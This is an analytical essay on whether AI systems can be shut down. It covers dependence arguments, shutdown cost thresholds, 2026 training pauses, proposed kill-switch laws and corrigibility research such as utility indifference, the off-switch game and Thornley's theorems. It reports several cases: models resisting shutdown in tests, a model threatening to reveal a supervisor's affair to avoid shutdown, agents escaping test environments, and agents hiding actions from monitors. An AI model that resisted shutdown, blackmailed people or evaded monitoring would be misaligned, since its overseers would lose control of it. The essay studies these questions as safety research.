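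2. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are so complex that people can't make them intelligently. The machines are then in effective control.
3. People can't just turn the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

This argument doesn't require machines that improve themselves or want anything. Suppose a city buys a program that sets the pumps and valves of its water supply better than its engineers did. The city doesn't replace the engineers when they retire, and it builds new districts that only the program can work out how to supply. Each of these decisions is sensible. Twenty years later the program hasn't changed and has never resisted anyone, but switching it off would leave people without water.

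The competitive pressure Vinge described also speeds up the drift towards dependence on machines. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions that machines make better will lose business to one that lets the machines decide.

But depending on something is different from losing control of it. People could hardly live without electricity grids, yet engineers repair them, governments regulate them, and both can change how the grids work. The city is in trouble only if nobody can adjust the program any more. Its water supply would then be a weak runaway, with the switch as the only control left, and using it would do the city more harm than it could bear.

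Kaczynski also wrote as if "the machines" could only be turned off all at once. The city could run two programs from different suppliers, or pay a few engineers to practise running the pumps by hand. Such precautions cost money every year and look wasteful until they are needed. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described is therefore likely wherever nobody insists on them, but people can prevent it.

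Paragraph 174 covers the case where people keep control. Kaczynski expected a "tiny elite" to control large systems, as he thought it already did. If he was right, most people would have no say in whether to use the switch.

Two technologists brought the passage to a much wider public. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and named the author only on the next page. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and was troubled by it before he knew that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

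Joy was right to treat the argument separately from its author, and it should be judged only on its steps. Kaczynski's remedy, a revolution to destroy industrial society in as many countries as possible at the same time, does not follow from it, because if people depend on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide, so would destroying industrial society.

### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

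Suppose that shutting a system down costs *S*, whether or not the system turns out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous and people leave it running, the harm costs *M*. With a probability *p* that it is dangerous, leaving it on costs *pM* on average, so a shutdown is worth it when

$$p > \frac{S}{M}$$

The table uses invented figures for a program that manages medicine deliveries across a country, where a missed danger would cost $1,000 million. It shows how the threshold rises as people come to depend on the program.

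| Degree of dependence | Cost of a shutdown | Shutdown is worth it if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| Staff still do part of the work themselves | $10 million | 1% |
| The staff have moved to other jobs but could return | $100 million | 10% |
| Few people remember how to do the work | $500 million | 50% |
| Nobody can do the work without the program | $2,000 million | never |

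Suppose that the program's monitors raise 50 alarms and only one is real, so that each alarm means a 2% chance of danger. In the first row, the operators should act on every alarm, because fifty shutdowns cost $500 million and prevent a loss of $1,000 million. In the second row, fifty shutdowns would cost $5,000 million, so sensible operators would ignore every alarm, including the real one. In the last row, which corresponds to Kaczynski's "suicide", stopping the program does more harm than the program would, so the operators would leave it running even if they were certain it was dangerous.

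Dependence raises the threshold only if it increases the harm from a shutdown by a larger factor than the harm from the danger itself. It can increase both, since a faulty program does more damage when a whole country relies on it. If *S* and *M* both grow tenfold, the threshold stays the same. Almost no harm from switching off a machine is as bad as the machine killing everyone, so the dependence argument is most convincing for moderate dangers.

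The threshold also depends on who bears the losses. A company that shuts down its own system loses the revenue, while strangers may suffer most of the harm from leaving it on. If the company would bear only a tenth of *M*, its threshold is ten times as high as the public's. In the first row, it would shut the system down at a 10% chance of danger instead of 1%.

Operators can also lower *S*. They lose much less by stopping a system for an hour to investigate, or by stopping one function while the rest continue, than by abandoning the system. This is a good reason to keep gentler controls working.

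### Joy's case for giving the technology up

Shutting down a technology is least disruptive before anyone relies on it. Joy proposed stopping even earlier, by not developing the most dangerous technologies. He called this *relinquishment*, which meant limiting certain kinds of research as well as certain products.

He applied it to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb, he wrote, explodes only once. He rejected two alternatives. Escaping into space would abandon most people on Earth, and the survivors might take their problems with them. A defensive shield, such as Drexler's proposed immune system against runaway nanomachines, might itself go wrong and attack the living world.

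His main precedent was the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to stop developing biological weapons. Creating such weapons took enormous effort, but others could then easily copy them, so the country was safer if it never developed them. International treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. This is a counterexample to Vinge's claim that a ban only lets someone else get there first.

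The biological weapons example is less encouraging on a closer look. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by renouncing biological ones (in the two-country example, *a* was small). The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. With AI, the advantage is large, and much of it is commercial.

Joy recognized most of this difficulty. He wrote that verifying a ban is as hard as telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Bans on nuclear weapons were relatively easy to verify because inspectors could detect radioactivity and mostly separate military from commercial uses. The technologies he feared had no such division. He therefore proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, online as well as at physical sites, with new protection for trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like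 the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so harmed them greatly.

He was too pessimistic in expecting that the new technologies would require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. Training the most capable AI models takes data centres that inspectors could find, although his description fits a model much better once it has been trained.

Joy's account of the atomic bomb is more troubling than Vinge's argument that competition would keep people going, because the physicists at Los Alamos continued after the competitor they feared had lost. Fear that Hitler might get the bomb first had driven them. When Germany surrendered, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing and the project went on. Joy attributed this to momentum, because the first test was close.

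### The replies to Joy

Some people wanted what the technology offered. Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, had said that if he could live to 200 with a body of silicon, he would take it. When Joy described his concern to him, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may well be right that people would get used to them, but in Kaczynski's argument that is how people drift into dependence.

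Kurzweil hoped for something near immortality, but according to Joy, he gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". That allows for a chance of failure close to one half, so he was not much more confident than Joy, who thought such estimates alarming. They disagreed mainly about how much the benefits were worth and whether anyone could enforce a ban. Kurzweil later argued that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian government and would drive the research underground, where less responsible people would do it. He accepted narrower bans, such as one on nanomachines that can copy themselves in the wild.

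*Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared on the Extropians' website a month after Joy's essay, called his thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic" and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. Even if he did ignore them, he could still have been right. The difficulty of enforcement is a serious objection to Joy's broad proposal, but a much weaker one to a narrow ban on something inspectors can see, such as training a model above a certain size.

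### War over the machines

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, expected people to fight over whether to build machines with godlike intelligence, which he called *artilects*. He set out this forecast at length in his 2005 book *The Artilect War*. *Cosmists* want to build artilects and consider it humanity's greatest task, while *Terrans* consider even a small risk of extermination unacceptable.

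The Terrans can win only before the artilects exist, so they have a reason to attack early. The Cosmists know this, so they have a reason to arm themselves first. De Garis predicted a war later in the twenty-first century that would kill billions of people.

His point about timing is sound, since people who expect to lose their only chance to stop something may act rashly while they still have it. The two armies are harder to believe in, because he assumed that most people would join one camp or the other and that neither would compromise. Someone who fears intelligent machines may also use them at work, own shares in the companies that build them and want them to cure a relative's illness. Such a person is more likely to vote for slower development than to start a war.

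De Garis expected people to fight over the decision, while Kaczynski expected them to make it without noticing, so they can't both be right about the same people. A soft takeoff, in which machines improve over years, makes Kaczynski's outcome more likely, whereas a sudden and visible jump in ability would give people a reason to fight.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in a way that reflected Vinge's argument about competition. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

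Within months, however, companies did pause some training. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said the pause lasted two weeks for one kind of training, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own models broke into outside organisations during tests.

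OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. During that time, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed test environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws.

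This is evidence that even a short pause can be useful, and of how much was wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed this in its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fix.

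Between these events, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted development to go more slowly without stopping. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he proposed three steps:

- AI companies should give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and limits, perhaps with exemptions from antitrust law.
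- Governments should seek a global agreement, above all with China, that deals with the risk of secret violations.

He also suggested checkpoints. When a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further. The decision would then be whether to continue rather than whether to pull the plug, and the developer would bear the burden of proof.

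Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that, in response, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours, even if it meant less growth. Vinge would have expected the industry to keep racing. The US government did not follow the laboratories. President Trump said later that month that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with China to set up a channel on AI safety.

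On 30 November Amodei published a second part. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was postponing its next flagship model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards first and had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and compliance. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing eleven days earlier, so it could afford to wait, but it also had new shareholders to answer to.

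A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability. Amodei argued that voluntary measures were not enough and that only law could make everyone comply.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic tries to set an example of responsible practice while also competing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to compete. Thezvi argues that the company could set the same example from second place. This is a fair objection to the claim that a careful company has to stay in front, though fewer rivals would probably copy a company that fell far behind.

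The pauses show that companies sometimes stop on their own despite competition, but they were short. If a rival doubles the ability of its models every four months, a company that stops completely for 11 days falls about 6% behind, and one that stops for six weeks falls about 21% behind. No company has yet stopped for long enough to lose its place. Vinge's argument therefore still stands for long pauses, and Amodei accepts much of it in calling for a law that binds everyone.

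These companies stopped training and internal use, which is an easier test of Kaczynski's argument than stopping services that customers relied on. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a deployed model could disrupt critical services. It also quotes Jason Rebholz, the head of a company that monitors AI agents, who compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. That would be expensive but far from suicide. Most organisations were doing the same work without AI agents a few years ago, and many of the people who did it are still there, though they will lose their skills if they don't use them.

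### What the law requires

As of late November 2026, no general federal law in the United States required developers to be able to shut down their models. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does require makers of high-risk systems to let human overseers interrupt those systems with a "stop" button or something similar. But the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit, and lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 and August 2028.

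In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. In November 2026 he released expert recommendations that include such a requirement. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency, and that the state could order a shutdown if they refused to act. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes this as a power to cap recursive self-improvement, so state law would cover the process Good and Yudkowsky wrote about.

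The legislature would have to approve these proposals, and California has no such shutdown power now, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. To order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Those limits would make a shutdown less disruptive, which should make officials more willing to order one.

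Politicians and executives disagree about who should control an AI kill switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, who wants companies, not the government, to control it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates says a switch is "not enough" and wants continuous automatic monitoring. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused, but answering a poll doesn't require people to give up a service they use.

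A company knows its own system best and can shut it down fastest, but it would lose revenue by doing so. A government bears more of the public's risk but may not notice the danger in time, or may shut down a system for political reasons. If both held a switch, either could stop a dangerous system, but there would be more false alarms.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill was still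 in committee on 26 November.

A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. An operator that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could not afford to refuse for long. One that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the fine and keep running the system. Lawsuits could make refusing more expensive. The week Newsom released his recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, which would make it pay for more of the harm.

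The bill also might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

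## Can a machine be built to accept being switched off?

A law that guarantees a working switch achieves little if the machine resists being switched off. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a machine can have a reason to resist without fearing death, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Engineers could guard the switch better, but several researchers have tried to remove the reason by designing a machine that gains nothing by resisting its operators.

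### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They list four minimum conditions:

- It tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
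- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They then studied a small part of the problem, a machine with a shutdown button. The obvious design gives the machine its normal goal until someone presses the button, and then rewards it for shutting down. This fails because the machine can compare the reward with what it would achieve by working. If the reward is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, and if the reward is worth less, it has a reason to prevent that.

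Suppose it expects to earn 100 points by working, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. It can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort of doing either reduces its earnings from work to 90 points. The table shows the points it can expect.

| Reward for shutting down | It leaves the button alone | It makes a press unlikely | It makes a press likely |
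|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 83 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | 189 |

If the reward for being switched off is too low, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button. If it is too high, the machine gains by getting them to press it, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might do deliberate harm for that purpose. When the machine expects to earn 100 points by working, a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but if it later finds a way to earn 300, the reward is too low again.

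The reward therefore has to change along with the machine's prospects. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would just have to take control of the explosives or the guard first, unless it was somehow indifferent to the outcome. Soares and colleagues worked out a version of this idea. Let $U_N$ be the machine's score on its normal goal and $U_S$ its score on a goal of shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the machine receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S + f$, where

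$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

*E* is the average score the machine expects, given what it has just done. The correction *f* raises the shutdown score to what the machine would have expected if it had gone on working. The machine then shuts down when someone presses the button, and it won't give up any of its expected score to make a press more or less likely.

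But this machine behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, which leads to strange choices. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. It could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the machine expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the correction gives it 10 points if it is. It therefore builds the arm. Such a machine would try to get itself shut down after bad luck and would stop people from shutting it down after good luck. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about the button might fix this.

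Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. A machine that would gain by misleading people still has a reason to look for a method the penalty doesn't cover, much as Weld and Etzioni's softbot could empty a file instead of deleting it. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. They preferred a machine that would never look for such a method, but none of their designs met all their conditions, and they called the problem "wide-open".

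In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend a machine whose goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), however, such a machine would rather shut down than do useful work. Its operators would therefore have to keep the switch out of its reach until it had finished a task, which would give it a reason to manipulate them. Goldstein and Robinson consider this danger less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

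### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, the machine can treat this as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

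Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$$

If the person always judges correctly, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it is 80% sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

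People make mistakes, however. If the person errs 30% of the time in either case, a good action goes ahead 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 10 = 5$$

That is less than 6, so the robot does better by ignoring the person.

More generally, if *p* is the probability that the action is good and *e* is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). For a robot that thinks its action is probably good, waiting is better only when

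$$e < 1 - p$$

The robot defers as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If it is 80% confident that it is right, it defers to a person who is wrong up to 20% of the time, but at 99% confidence the limit falls to 1%. If it is completely certain, it defers only to someone who never makes a mistake.

This is a serious limitation, because a more capable machine will often be more confident. If its confidence is justified, ignoring people does little harm on average, but if it isn't, the machine will override the people who could have corrected it, just when they most need the switch.

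Sometimes a machine should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off. For adults, they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 30% of the time when the stakes are 10 would err about once in 5,000 times when the stakes are 100. That would make deferring to people much more attractive for important decisions, but the formula is too optimistic when people don't understand what the machine is proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the formula and works out the machine's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

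Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty alone does not make a machine corrigible. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will learn from their reactions, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop the drugging by switching it off. Such a machine accepts correction only on questions that its designers left open. The off-switch game assumes that they defined the goal correctly and left only the details uncertain.

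### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which machines would interfere with a shutdown button. His three theorems cover a wider range of machines than the earlier results. When he writes that a machine prefers something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

According to the first theorem, if six conditions hold, a machine that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers what will happen after a press will try to cause it. The conditions include that the machine thinks at least one step ahead and that it doesn't object to the act of tampering with the button.

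A safe machine would therefore have no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful machine can hardly avoid having one. In Thornley's example, a machine discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between three facts in a short run and two in a long run. It must then prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one, because it prefers four facts to three in short runs. By the same reasoning, there is at most one long result for each short result where the machine has no preference between the two. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one, and each preference gives it a reason to influence how long it runs.

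A machine suited to long projects must be patient, which means sometimes giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. Thornley's third theorem is that such a machine will in some cases also give up something now to control the shutdown button later, and that the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that these theorems leave out the request to shut down. He compares the machine to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, so a machine that cares about what people want has a reason to comply. Thorstad accepts that machines won't always do what people want, but thinks this falls far short of showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

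He is right that the theorems don't show that real machines will resist. But his reply depends on the machine caring enough about human wishes, and people most need a shutdown button when the machine's developers have failed to make it care.

Thornley's own solution gives up *completeness*, the assumption that a machine either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. The slightest improvement to one outcome turns exact indifference into a preference, but a *preferential gap* can survive small improvements. For example, someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm adds $100 to its offer.

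Thorstad describes the resulting design, called POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A POST machine prefers a run that brings five facts to one that brings four if both last equally long, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts each would bring. Shutdown changes the length of the run, so the machine has no reason to give anything up to prevent it.

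Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2026 with simulated agents that collect coins on a grid and can lengthen the game by pressing a button. They trained the agents to collect as many coins as possible in the time available and to choose the short game about as often as the long one. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the best possible score on both goals.

Thorstad objects that this makes the agents much less useful. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 99, an ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects 99, while an agent that chooses each game half the time averages 50. The second agent still gets the highest possible usefulness score, because the test compares it only with the best result for a game of the same length.

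This is a real drawback, but it comes partly from the safety that Thornley wants, because an agent that extends its own run whenever that is worthwhile also has a reason to resist shutdown. When a longer run would be worthwhile, its operators could extend the run themselves. A bigger doubt is whether training that works for agents on a small grid would also work for one with thousands of ways to affect how long it runs.

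### Do language models comply?

Developers of today's language models generally don't specify a goal as a formula, so researchers have to test whether the models accept shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran the best-known test, which Thorstad describes. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and answered further problems.

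OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

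Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that much of this came from ambiguous instructions. The models were told to solve the problems and then told of a shutdown that would prevent this, but not which mattered more. In the DeepMind team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7% of runs. The other 93% were not all sabotage, because the team counted any other response as a failure, including an attempt to save its work. A warning that it must allow a shutdown raised the figure to 84%. When the instructions also stated that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it, and the same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini.

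This is good evidence that the models were trying to finish the task and had no strong survival instinct. It is much weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, because his chess robot has no survival instinct either. A model that obstructs a shutdown to finish some maths problems is doing what he predicted. Encouragingly, a clear instruction outweighed the models' reason to resist, but people had to word it carefully and give it in advance.

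In another test from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that Palisade's models weren't doing anything that could cause a catastrophe. He adds that the resistance in Palisade's study came largely from one of the thirteen models.

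Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested a much wider range of situations in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took records of AI agents doing programming work, inserted a shutdown request at a random point and asked a model to continue from there. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator.

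The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results. Its last column shows how often a model stopped because of a fake request in a file it was reading. Stopping is wrong in that case because anyone could have written the request.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped by a fake request |
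|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown requests it couldn't verify but none of those it could, so some of what looks like resistance is reasonable suspicion. Gemini 3.1 Pro complies too readily with requests it can't verify, so a stranger who can place text in a file could probably switch it off.

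Suspicion that a request is fake doesn't explain every failure, since 61% of the failures in the recorded sessions with developers came after a model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished work. In another, it received a message to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, and it took this as a reason to hurry.

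Even a low failure rate matters when many agents are running at once. If 700 agents, about as many as joined the Hugging Face attack, each have an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring a request to stop, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will keep running.

These tests measure only how a model responds to a request it has already received. Biyani and colleagues note that a model that manipulated its operators into never sending one would get a perfect score. They also gave the models ordinary programming tasks, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave if it had picked up a harmful goal of its own in training. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The sessions with developers should reduce this problem, since outside AI judges found them about as hard to tell from normal use as genuine conversations were.

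### Would it build successors that accept shutdown?

A machine that accepts its own shutdown might still build another machine that doesn't. Arbital's *Utility indifference* therefore aims for a switch that an AI wants to keep even when it can modify itself. The version of indifference that Soares and colleagues analysed falls far short of this aim.

In their example, such a machine writes software to control the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the job is worth 100 points, or 99 if the machine makes the machinery obey shutdown commands. Its shutdown goal gives a score of 0 if the machinery stops safely and minus one million if it keeps going. This penalty doesn't deter the machine, because once someone presses the button, the correction *f* raises the score to whatever the machine would have expected by carrying on. Obedient machinery is therefore worth 99 whether or not anyone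 presses the button, and unstoppable machinery is worth 100, so the machine makes the machinery unstoppable. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the correction would grow by the same amount.

Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but according to Soares and colleagues, it makes the machine act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Ordering a machine to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else isn't a good solution either, because the machine might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much it should sacrifice to preserve that behaviour.

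Thornley's definition of a shutdownable machine doesn't cover this problem. He explains in a footnote that corrigibility, unlike his own notion, also requires a machine to stay correctable as it modifies itself and creates new agents. A POST machine has no reason to prolong its own run, but that doesn't give it a reason to spend effort making its successor easy to stop.

The off-switch game is more promising here. A robot that wants what is best for a person, and trusts that person's judgement, has a reason to build a successor that also waits for approval. But self-improvement can end this deference without changing the machine's goal, because the successor may know more and be more confident in its own judgement. Suppose the first machine expects to be wrong 20% of the time, each new generation halves that figure, and the people in charge are wrong 3% of the time. The first three generations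 defer to them, but the fourth does not, because it expects to be wrong only 2.5% of the time.

There is little direct evidence about what current models would do when faced with shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* summarises reports of models protecting other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. For now, people decide how to train each new model and can test whether it stops when told to. If machines took over that work, as Good and Yudkowsky expected, people would have to rely on one machine to make the next one corrigible.
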